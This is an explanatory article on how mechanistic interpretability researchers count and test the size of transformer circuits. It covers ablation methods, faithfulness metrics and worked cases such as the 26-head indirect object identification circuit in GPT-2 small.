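# Reported sizes of transformer circuits and attribution graphs

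## What a circuit is and how its size is counted

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. In language models, researchers usually study circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that they think produces one behaviour, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to 26 of the attention heads (a type of component) in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

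Most papers on circuits report size as a number of heads, edges, neurons or features. Researchers generally take a smaller circuit to be easier to understand, and it is certainly easier to check. Proving that no smaller part of a circuit would be enough requires trying every subset of it. Senthil Kumar (2026) notes in *Circuit Condensation* that a computer can go through the 8,192 subsets of 13 edges but not the 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of 400 edges. Reported sizes are hard to compare because researchers divide up the network in different ways and hold their circuits to different tests. For example, one cannot tell from the numbers alone whether a circuit of 26 heads is a larger or smaller part of a model than a circuit of 400 edges.

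### The transformer as a graph

A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token embedding, and a stack of layers then processes these lists. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in all.

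It is natural to picture the layers as a chain in which each one hands its result to the next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed a more useful picture, built around what they call the residual stream. This is a running sum, one for each token position, of the embedding and of everything that the heads and MLP layers have produced so far. If r(i) is the sum after layer i, a(i) the output of that layer's heads and m(i) the output of its MLP layer, then

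r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), where r(0) is the embedding.

Every head and MLP layer reads its input from this sum and adds its output to it. A component in the tenth layer can therefore read what a head wrote in the second, even if nothing in between used it. Elhage and colleagues also showed that multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one gives "virtual weights" that connect the two directly, however far apart they are.

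The components are the nodes of a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one. The last node represents the logits, which are the model's scores for all possible next tokens. Because nearly every pair of components has an edge, the number of edges grows much faster than the number of components.

### Nodes, edges and finer units

A node is whatever unit the researcher treats as one piece, such as a single attention head. According to the definitions in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), what nodes and edges represent depends on both the architecture and the granularity the user chooses.

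An edge is a direct connection by which one node's output enters another node's input. A head that detects a repeated name may have an edge to a later head that uses this information. An attention head computes a query and a key from its input, which together determine which positions it reads from, and a value, which determines what it copies from them. Many researchers count these as separate inputs, each with its own incoming edges, which is called the query/key/value split. GPT-2 small has 2,041 edges if all the heads of a layer share one input, as in Senthil Kumar's graph. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a finer graph, in which the same model has about 32,000.

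Components can also be counted once for each token position. A head at the second "John" is then one node, and the same head at "store" is another. Wang and colleagues counted this way when they reported that their circuit contained 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. Its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Automatic methods mostly make a single decision about each edge for the whole prompt. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found that an edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can then score near zero, and that an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year, their position-specific circuits were about as faithful as circuits that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

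A neuron is a single number in the model's activations, the values that the network computes as it processes a prompt. The word usually refers to the units within an MLP layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits made from the values just before an MLP layer's last matrix multiplication with circuits made from the layer's outputs. On a test of subject-verb agreement in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, the circuits made from the earlier values were about 100 times smaller. Some previous counts of "neurons" are counts of the layer's outputs.

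A feature is a direction in the activations, a combination of many neurons, that is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. For example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes features that detect whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers obtain features by training an auxiliary network, in that paper a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the activations from a small number of these directions at a time. The reconstruction is never perfect. *Sparse Feature Circuits* assigns the remainder, 1–15% of the variance, to error nodes, which count towards the size of a circuit although no one knows what they represent.

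### How researchers test a circuit

A proposed circuit is a hypothesis, and the standard test is whether the circuit can perform the task alone. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, leaves the circuit's parts as they are, replaces the values of all other parts, and compares the output with that of the intact model. This replacement is called ablation, and three kinds of replacement value are common.

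Zero ablation sets the value to zero. This is simple, but Wang and colleagues objected that zero is arbitrary. They argued that later components may rely on the value's usual average as a constant, and then fail for reasons unrelated to the task. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the value with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference set kept the sentence templates and filled them with three unrelated names, so the average preserved the sentence's grammar but erased the information about which name occurs twice.

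Interchange ablation, also known as resample ablation or activation patching, uses the value that the same part takes on one changed prompt, for example the same sentence with different names. Senthil Kumar writes it as a formula for the input to a component r:

input to r = Σ [ z·a + (1 − z)·ã ], summed over all earlier components,

where a is an earlier component's output on the original prompt, ã its output on the changed prompt, and z is 1 if the edge to r belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not.

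The choice of replacement partly determines which edges belong to the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) demonstrated this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny transformer whose program they knew exactly. At each position, it computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Interchange ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the circuit doesn't need the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit for the same program has to include the edge and is one edge larger.

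A circuit's score also depends on whether the test ablates nodes or edges. Ablating a node replaces the value it sends to everything downstream, whereas ablating an edge changes the input of only one recipient. Wang and colleagues scored the 26-head circuit at 87% by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues retested it by ablating edges at the specified positions and obtained a median well over 100%.

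### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

These percentages measure faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measured it by the logit difference, the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, hence the 87%. Marks and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues after them, also subtract what remains when everything is ablated:

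faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the chosen measure, C the circuit, M the full model and ∅ the model with every node ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model. Conmy and colleagues instead used KL divergence, which compares the circuit's and the model's probabilities for every possible next token and is zero when they are identical.

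Scores above 1 are common, because some components push against the right answer and a circuit that omits them does better than the model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 heads reached a margin of +0.89 on one type of prompt, compared with +0.55 for the intact model and −0.64 for a random set of heads. The random set's result shows that the choice of heads matters. But exceeding the model's margin is still a departure from its behaviour, and a higher score does not always mean a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports pairs of circuits of equal size in which the one scored as more faithful was worse at reproducing the intact model's behaviour on new prompts.

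A faithful circuit can also leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. To test for this, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of nodes from the circuit and from the full model and check that the two still perform alike. In the example, removing the pathway that the researcher found leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, while the model still answers using the other pathway. Marks and colleagues use a check that takes less computation, in which they ablate only the circuit and see whether the model loses the behaviour. Completeness tends to require more nodes than faithfulness. For some of the prompts in *Sparse Transformer*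 (2026), a few neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction, yet ablating them left much of the predicted word's probability intact.

Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit should contain no unnecessary nodes. Wang and colleagues require each node to make a noticeable difference once some suitable set of other nodes is removed. Other nodes are removed because a backup's effect shows only when the part it stands in for is missing. A circuit can pass a check of single nodes without being the smallest possible. Hadad and colleagues construct a three-node circuit in which two nodes carry the same signal and cancel each other out. Removing either of the two spoils the result, but removing both restores it, so one node would have been enough.

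### Counting a toy circuit

A very small transformer might have six nodes in a fixed order: the embedding, head A, MLP layer 1, head B, MLP layer 2 and the logits. Each node has an edge to every later one, which makes 15 edges. Suppose that, for some behaviour, head A reads the embedding, head B reads both the embedding and head A, and the logits depend on both heads, while the MLP layers do nothing useful. The circuit for that behaviour has four nodes and five edges.

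Two more assumptions allow further counts. The first is that the prompt has ten tokens and each head matters at only one of them. The second is that, when each head's query, key and value inputs are treated separately, head A takes all three from the embedding, while head B takes its key from head A and the other two from the embedding.

| Unit | In the circuit | In the whole graph | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
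| Nodes | 4 | 6 | 67% |
| Attention heads only | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Heads at a token position | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Edges | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| Edges with query/key/value split | 8 | 23 | 35% |

All five rows describe the same mechanism. A researcher who starts from the nodes might arrive at a sixth figure by counting all six possible edges among the four nodes, including the unused one from the embedding to the logits. Miller and colleagues note that Conmy and colleagues included every edge between two important nodes when they converted the results of node-based methods.

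A reported size therefore needs four accompanying facts: the unit counted, the total the circuit was taken from, the stopping rule, and the circuit's faithfulness on a stated set of prompts. The table gives the unit and the total.

The stopping rule is the threshold or target that determines when to stop removing or adding parts. The method of Conmy and colleagues deletes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold τ, so a higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Senthil Kumar accepts a circuit if its accuracy is within 0.05 of the full graph's. In the toy graph, suppose the edge from head A to the logits accounts for 4% of the logit difference. The circuit then has four edges at a target of 95% faithfulness and five at 99%, with four nodes in both cases.

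A small count can mislead if it is reported without the circuit's faithfulness and the prompts used to measure it. Marks and colleagues used a high threshold to keep one circuit small enough to label by hand, and reported a faithfulness of 0.21 for its 86 nodes. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit with 5% of the edges, found on sentences about two people, scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. *Sparse Transformer* gives a count that is much easier to interpret. Its circuits needed a median of 12 neurons to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.95, and those for 15 of 16 prompts in the style of simple children's stories reached that level within a limit of 50 neurons.

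## The indirect object identification circuit: 26 attention heads

Miller and colleagues call the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small the most studied circuit in language models. Wang and colleagues found it by hand over several rounds of experiments, judging in each round which heads had a large enough effect to include. They had no single stopping rule, and another team could reasonably have made different decisions about half of the heads.

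### The task

Indirect object identification (IOI) means completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, using 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects. Either the subject's name or the indirect object's can come first.

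On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. The circuit is meant to explain why the model scores "Mary" above "John", and it doesn't have to explain why the model predicts a name at all, because mean ablation leaves that information in place. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the step of predicting a name.

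GPT-2 small does worse under a stricter test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) counted a success only if the first word the model generated was the right name. The model succeeded on 79.7% of the 300 prompts and failed on 42 of the 45 in which the object was "the keys". The 26-head circuit describes what the model does on average, but the model fails for some names, such as Lisa. The post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* found these failures by running all 9 million sentences that the original templates allow when the subject's name comes first.

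### Tracing the heads back from the output

A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any name that occurs twice, and giving the one left. Wang and colleagues found groups of heads that roughly match these steps. They worked backwards from the logits, at each stage finding the earlier heads that directly affected the part they had just identified.

To measure direct effects, they introduced a method called path patching. For one head and one later part of the model, it works as follows:

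1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and store what every head produces.
2. Run the original sentence again, holding every head at its stored value except the one under study, which gets its value from the changed sentence. The MLP layers run as usual.
3. Record the value that the later part computes in this run.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the later part set to the recorded value, and see how much the logit difference changes.

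The change cannot travel through other heads, because step 2 holds them fixed. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

In the first round, Wang and colleagues measured each head's effect on the logits. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, stood out for raising the logit difference. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) These heads attend to, or read from, the right name, which gets 59% of their attention on average. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the model's representation of a name through each head's weights and looked at the five highest-scoring tokens. The name was among them in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three the name mover heads. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend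 to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these negative name mover heads limit the model's loss when it makes a mistake.

The next round looked for whatever makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) affect the name movers' queries. They attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to that name, so Wang and colleagues called them S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. These heads pass on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. By altering each signal separately, Wang and colleagues found that

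logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T,

where P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and T is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. The position of the repeated name matters more than its identity.

The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching to their values identified four heads that are active at the second "John". Two of these, 0.1 and 3.0, are duplicate token heads, which attend to the first "John". The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it, in this case "went". Induction heads depend on previous token heads, which record at each position what the preceding token was. The circuit has two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11.

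If the model works by detecting repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The model then scored the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, this happened 0.4% of the time.

In the last round, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, other heads had become the main contributors. They picked eight of these and called them backup name mover heads. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the wrong one. Wang and colleagues suspect that this redundancy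 comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they did not test the idea.

### From 23 heads to 26

The heads described so far total 23. Wang and colleagues report the other three in an appendix, where they apply path patching to the keys of the S-inhibition heads instead of the values. They call these heads "fuzzy" because their attention is spread out. They class head 0.10 as a fuzzy duplicate token head because it attends to the first "John" but also to the words in between. They class heads 5.8 and 5.9, which attend weakly to the word after the first "John", as fuzzy induction heads.

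| Class | Heads in the main text | Added in the appendix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | | 3 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | | 2 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | | 4 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | 5.8, 5.9 | 4 |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | | 2 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | | 8 |
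| All classes | 23 | 3 | 26 |

Wang and colleagues give a third number, 28 heads in seven classes, in the abstract on the ICLR conference website. The paper's own abstract gives 26, and an appendix lists each of them, so 26 is the number to use.

### What the 87% depends on

The faithfulness score of 87% reflects the gap of 0.46 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's. Besides the choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges, Miller and colleagues found several details of the method that move this score:

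- Interchange ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant.
- Scores were lower if the test ignored the token positions that Wang and colleagues specified for each head.
- Scores were higher on sentences that name the subject first, and they rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template.
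- Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores.

Scores also vary widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences.

### Does every head belong?

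In Wang and colleagues' test of minimality, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's 3.56. Their table lists a logit difference of 2.62 for the whole circuit, but the gap of 0.46 between the model and the circuit implies 3.10. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the table's figures are best compared with one another.

The 1% threshold is low. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely exceed it, since removing either one changes the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 in a circuit that has already lost its name movers and negative heads. Changes in either direction count, so name mover 9.6 passes even though removing it after the other two name movers raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

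The fuzzy heads have a larger effect than their name suggests. Once the other two duplicate token heads have been removed, removing 0.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.66 to 0.60. The same test on 3.0, which the main text describes, unlike 0.10, lowers it less, from 1.05 to 0.60. A count of 23 would leave out heads with larger measured effects than some of those it includes.

### A 13-head circuit is just as faithful

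For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a 13-head circuit that they call naive. It has the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two heads each from the duplicate token, induction and previous token classes, but no backup, negative or fuzzy heads. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's differs by 0.46.

The negative heads probably explain much of this. Removing both from the 26-head circuit raises its logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07. Omitting them from the naive circuit therefore improves its score, which can offset the loss from omitting the backup heads. Faithfulness alone gives no reason to report more than 13 heads.

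The argument for 26 rests on completeness, which means that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both similarly. The model performs almost as well without its name movers because the backup heads take over, while the naive circuit has no backups and fails. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, they found large differences between the model and the naive circuit, but only small ones between the model and the 26-head circuit.

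They then searched greedily for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time and always choosing a head that widened the mismatch. Removing the sets they found left the 26-head circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The match with the 87% for faithfulness is a coincidence.) One of the sets consisted of 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9, which come from three different classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the circuit was missing. The extra 13 heads make the circuit more complete than the naive circuit under ordinary removals, but the two circuits did about equally badly in this search.

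Accepting the case for backup heads doesn't settle how many to include. Wang and colleagues write that they "arbitrarily" kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. A different threshold could have changed the number. They add that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, so we can't use its behaviour to judge whether eight is right.

### The MLP layers

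All 26 components are attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on heads because only heads move information between token positions. They left all 12 MLP layers running in every test of the circuit, so they tested the 26 heads together with those layers.

The attention heads can't do the task without the MLP layers. Ablating the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, so the model prefers the wrong name. Ablating any one of the other 11 does little harm, but ablating all 11 together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The task must depend on some of these layers, and Wang and colleagues left it to others to find out which.

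### The same circuit as 1,041 edges

The automatic method of Conmy and colleagues recovers nine of the 26 heads in one run. They needed a list of edges to compare with its output, but Wang and colleagues had drawn arrows between classes of heads, not between individual heads. Conmy and colleagues replaced each arrow with edges between every head in one class and every head in the other, then added the connections between these heads and the MLP layers, the input and the output. The result has 1,041 of the 32,923 edges in a graph with separate queries, keys and values.

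Most of these edges are not connections between heads. The class sizes show this if the arrows are the ones described above:

- Four S-inhibition heads feed the queries of 13 name movers of all kinds, which gives 52 edges.
- Seven duplicate token and induction heads feed the keys and values of four S-inhibition heads, which gives 56.
- Two previous token heads feed the keys and values of four induction heads, which gives 16.

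That is 124 of the 1,041 edges. Nearly all of the other 917 involve an MLP layer, the input or the output, none of which are included in the count of 26 attention heads.

This version of the circuit has a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the model, and a KL divergence of 0.44. It recovers 79% of the model's logit difference, but this isn't comparable with the earlier 87% and doesn't show that the rewriting made the circuit worse, because Conmy and colleagues used a different method. They used 50 prompts from a single template, which is why the model's logit difference is 4.11 and not 3.56, and they applied interchange ablation to edges.

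They also doubted that the 1,041 edges were the right ones, writing that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) supports the point about unnecessary edges, reporting that about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges can be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

### Later work on the same heads

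Researchers have mostly reused the list of 26 heads, with some disagreement about its members. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) traced the task through sparse features, using one example sentence and a variant of it, and matched the features to ten heads. Seven are among the 26. The other three are 3.2, 4.1 and 7.6, though 4.1 may be a misprint for 4.11. Two sentences are weak evidence for adding heads to the circuit, which Wang and colleagues tested on thousands of sentences.

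The numbers are also specific to GPT-2 small. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and found one active negative head, compared with two in GPT-2 small.

The negative name mover heads are the easiest to leave out of the count. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, checks six discovery algorithms against the IOI heads, but its list of reference classes omits the negative name movers. With Wang and colleagues' class sizes, that list would contain 24 heads.

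## Other circuits found by hand

After the IOI circuit was found, researchers used the same kind of patching to trace circuits for other tasks and in much larger models. They differed in which components they counted and how far back from the output they traced, so the sizes they report do not all measure the same thing.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, looked for the components responsible. They generated 10,000 sentences from this template, using 120 nouns for things that last, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", and scored the model by

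probability difference = Σ p(y) over all y > s, minus Σ p(y) over all y ≤ s,

where s is the last two digits of the start year and p(y) is the probability of the two-digit end year y. The score is 1 if the model puts all its probability on later years and −1 if it puts all of it on the same year or earlier ones. GPT-2 small averages 81.7%.

The path patching experiments used a second version of each sentence, with a start year ending in 01. If the original start year ends in 32, a component that favours the years after 32 will favour all the years after 01 in the second version. Patching in its output from that version therefore moves probability to wrong answers.

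MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 turned out to have the largest direct effects on the logits. But MLP layers cannot look back at the start year, so attention heads must bring it to the end of the sentence. Hanna and colleagues went through the four MLP layers from last to first to see what each depends on. MLP layers 11 and 10 depend mainly on the MLP layers before them, and MLP 9 also depends on head 9.1. MLP 8 depends on six heads: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. (Two figure captions name heads 7.11 and 8.10 instead, apparently by mistake.)

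The circuit has seven heads and four MLP layers, or 11 of the model's 156 components. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the last position. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the scores of later years, and MLP 11 does the same for roughly the first 50 years after the start. MLP 8 works mostly through the other three MLPs. Patching its direct connection to the logits lowers performance by 14%, compared with 39% for its connections to the later MLP layers.

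To test the circuit, the researchers gave the real sentence only to these components and the 01 version to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%. They report this as 89.5% of the original 81.7%, although the ratio is actually 89.0%. When they swapped the inputs, so that only the circuit got the 01 version, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

The 11 components do not cover the whole path from the input. In this test, the seven heads receive the real sentence through all the earlier layers, so the result depends on those layers delivering the start year in a usable form. In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues traced the heads' values back to the tokens and added heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and MLP layers 0 to 3. This longer circuit has 10 heads and eight MLP layers, or 18 of 156 components, and scores 71.5%. It still leaves out whatever produces the heads' queries, which were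 always computed from the real sentence. The queries probably matter somewhat, because patching both the queries and the keys reduced the shorter circuit's performance by 15%.

When Conmy and colleagues converted the circuit into edges, they had to decide which connections to the untraced queries to include. All the early connections together would have made up more than half of the total edges, so they compromised and included only those from the early MLP layers. The resulting circuit has 262 edges and is different from the 68-edge circuit that their automatic method found for the same task.

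Counting whole MLP layers also hides how little of each layer may be involved. MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and Hanna and colleagues found that patching most of them individually had almost no effect. No single neuron computes the comparison between years, but the ten most important together produce a rough version of greater-than. The node "MLP 10" could therefore stand for ten neurons or several hundred, depending on how precise the comparison has to be.

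The size also depends on the prompts. The original circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences of the form "started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges. On a rising list of years it recovered only 67.8%, and adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%. GPT-2 small also uses the same components when a sentence gives the end year first and asks for the start year, and it wrongly predicts a later year.

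### Docstrings in a four-layer model

A docstring is text in a Python program that describes a function. One common style lists the function's arguments in order, each on a line that starts with ":param". In 2023 Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak studied how a small language model predicts the next name in such a list. Their model has four layers with eight attention heads each and no MLP layers, so a list of heads can cover everything between the input and the output.

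The model can do this task in more than one way, for example by counting lines. To isolate one method, Heimersheim and Janiak added extra arguments to the function's definition so that counting gives the wrong answer. The model has to find the most recently described argument in the definition and copy the name that follows it. If the docstring has just described "size", and "files" comes after "size" in the definition, the answer is "files". The model chose the right name on 56% of these prompts, compared with about 75% on ordinary docstrings and 17% by chance.

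Patching activations from prompts with different argument names traced the answer to two streams of information that meet in the last layer. In the definition, information about "size" moves to the position of "files". In the docstring, the final position receives the information that "size" was the last argument described. The heads in the last layer match the two to find the answer, "files".

| Role | Heads |
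|---|---|
| Copy the answer from the definition to the final position | 3.0, 3.6 |
| Carry each name in the definition forward to the next name | 1.4, 2.0 |
| Find the last name in the docstring (an induction head) | 1.4 |
| Record the preceding token, for the induction head to use | 0.2 |
| Indicate which docstring line is the most recent | 0.4 |
| Re-encode the current token | 0.5 |
| Keep heads 3.0 and 3.6 from attending to names in the docstring | 1.2 |

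The circuit has eight heads, a quarter of the model's 32. Head 1.4 appears twice because it has different functions at different positions, so counting heads separately at each position would give a higher total.

With all other heads ablated, the eight heads chose the right name 42% of the time, compared with 56% for the full model. Chance accuracy is 17%, so the circuit recovers 25 of the model's 39 percentage points above chance, or 64%. Adding head 1.0 raised the accuracy to 48%, and adding 0.1 and 2.3 as well raised it to 58%. These 11 heads slightly outperform the full model, but Heimersheim and Janiak had explained only the first eight. Matching the full model is a modest target, since ablating heads 0.0 and 2.2 raises its accuracy to 72%.

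Heads 0.2 and 0.4 belong to the circuit only under some definitions. Their output depends on the prompt's layout, not the argument names, so interchange ablation with new names has little effect on them. Heimersheim and Janiak included them because of other experiments and the heads' attention patterns. Conmy and colleagues left both out when they expressed the circuit as 37 of the model's 1,377 edges.

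The rewritten circuit does much worse than expected from the 42%. Its average logit difference between the right name and the highest-scoring wrong one is −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model. According to *Docstring official*, a documentation page for code that reproduces the circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak tested whole heads and not the specific edges they had described. Their diagram of how the eight heads connect was therefore a hypothesis when it was published, although they had measured the heads' accuracy. They also left some token positions unspecified, so the code includes every position from the first relevant argument in the definition to the end of the prompt.

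### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla 70B

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, answers multiple-choice exam questions on six subjects. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers examined how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter, A, B, C or D, and set aside how it knows the answer. A 7-billion-parameter version seems to lack the step from text to letter. When it had to give the letter, it got 26% of the full set of exam questions right, close to chance, while the 70-billion-parameter model got 68% right.

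Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP layer, for a total of 5,200 components. Patching them one by one would take a long time, but a single run of the model gives all their direct effects for one question, because the components' outputs add up in the residual stream. For each component, Lieberum and colleagues took its contribution to the correct letter, subtracted its average contribution to the four letters, and averaged the result over 128 questions.

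They then ranked the components and kept the top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers), which make up 0.9% of all components and together supply 80% of the positive direct effect. The 80% was the cutoff for choosing components and doesn't measure faithfulness. The total excludes components that push against the right letter.

To test how much the 45 components matter together, Lieberum and colleagues ran the model on one question while replacing the outputs of all 45 with their values from another question. They then checked whether the model gave the right letter for the second question. The replacement recovered most of the accuracy, although the exact figures appear only in a chart.

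This test is much easier to pass than the one Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit, where a late head depends on what the earlier heads in the circuit compute. In the Chinchilla test, the 45 outputs are copied from a run of the whole model on the second question, so the other 5,155 components have already helped compute the answer. The result shows that the answer reaches the output through these 45 components, but not that they could compute it on their own. The figure of 45 counts only output components, and a circuit from the question to the letter would be larger.

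Lieberum and colleagues traced some of the computation that feeds the output heads. The most important output heads, which they call correct letter heads, attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. Which letter they attend to depends partly on "content gatherer" heads such as 24.18, which move information from the text of the right answer to the last position. A scattered set of MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, writes each letter's identity at its position so that the correct letter heads can copy it. The researchers call these findings preliminary. They did not find out how the model combines the words of each answer, or how the content gatherers select the right one.

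Even the list of 45 is uncertain, because some of the components may contribute little in the end. A component's total effect, which includes everything it changes through later components, often differs from its direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. On questions where B was the right answer, almost all of the 45 had a negative total effect, which the researchers could not explain. They considered dropping components with small total effects but kept them because the results varied so much between questions.

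### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues traced a longer path in Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with an unfinished sentence about one of them, such as "Box F contains the". The model names the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

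They counted each head at a particular token position as a node, and worked backwards from the logits with path patching. The resulting circuit has 72 nodes in four groups, listed here in the order in which information passes through them:

- Five heads at the first mention of the box's label, in "The apple is in Box F", collect information about that part of the list.
- Twenty heads at the second mention of the label, in "Box F contains the", read this information.
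- Seven heads at the last token bring it to the end of the prompt.
- Forty heads at the last token use it to attend to "apple" and copy that word to the output.

Further patching showed that the middle two groups mainly pass on the position of the correct object in the list. The researchers could not establish what the first group of five contributes, and named it based only on its attention patterns.

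The 72 nodes in the published list represent 67 distinct heads, or 6.5% of the model's 1,024, because head 11.23 appears in three groups and heads 12.23, 13.0 and 13.14 appear in two each.

Path patching ranks the heads but doesn't give a cutoff, so Prakash and colleagues first chose group sizes of 5, 25, 10 and 50, for a total of 90 nodes. They then removed every node that improved the circuit's performance by less than 1% in a test where some other heads of its group were missing, which left 72. Because they kept only nodes that help, the circuit has no counterpart to the negative heads in the IOI circuit.

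With the outputs of heads outside the circuit replaced by their averages, the circuit was right 66% of the time, the same as the full model. Random circuits of the same size were almost never right. Prakash and colleagues report this match as a faithfulness of 1.00. The score compares average accuracy over 500 prompts, so the circuit and the model may succeed on different prompts. As with the IOI circuit, the MLP layers are not counted but all kept running in the test, so the 1.00 measures the 72 nodes and 32 MLP layers together.

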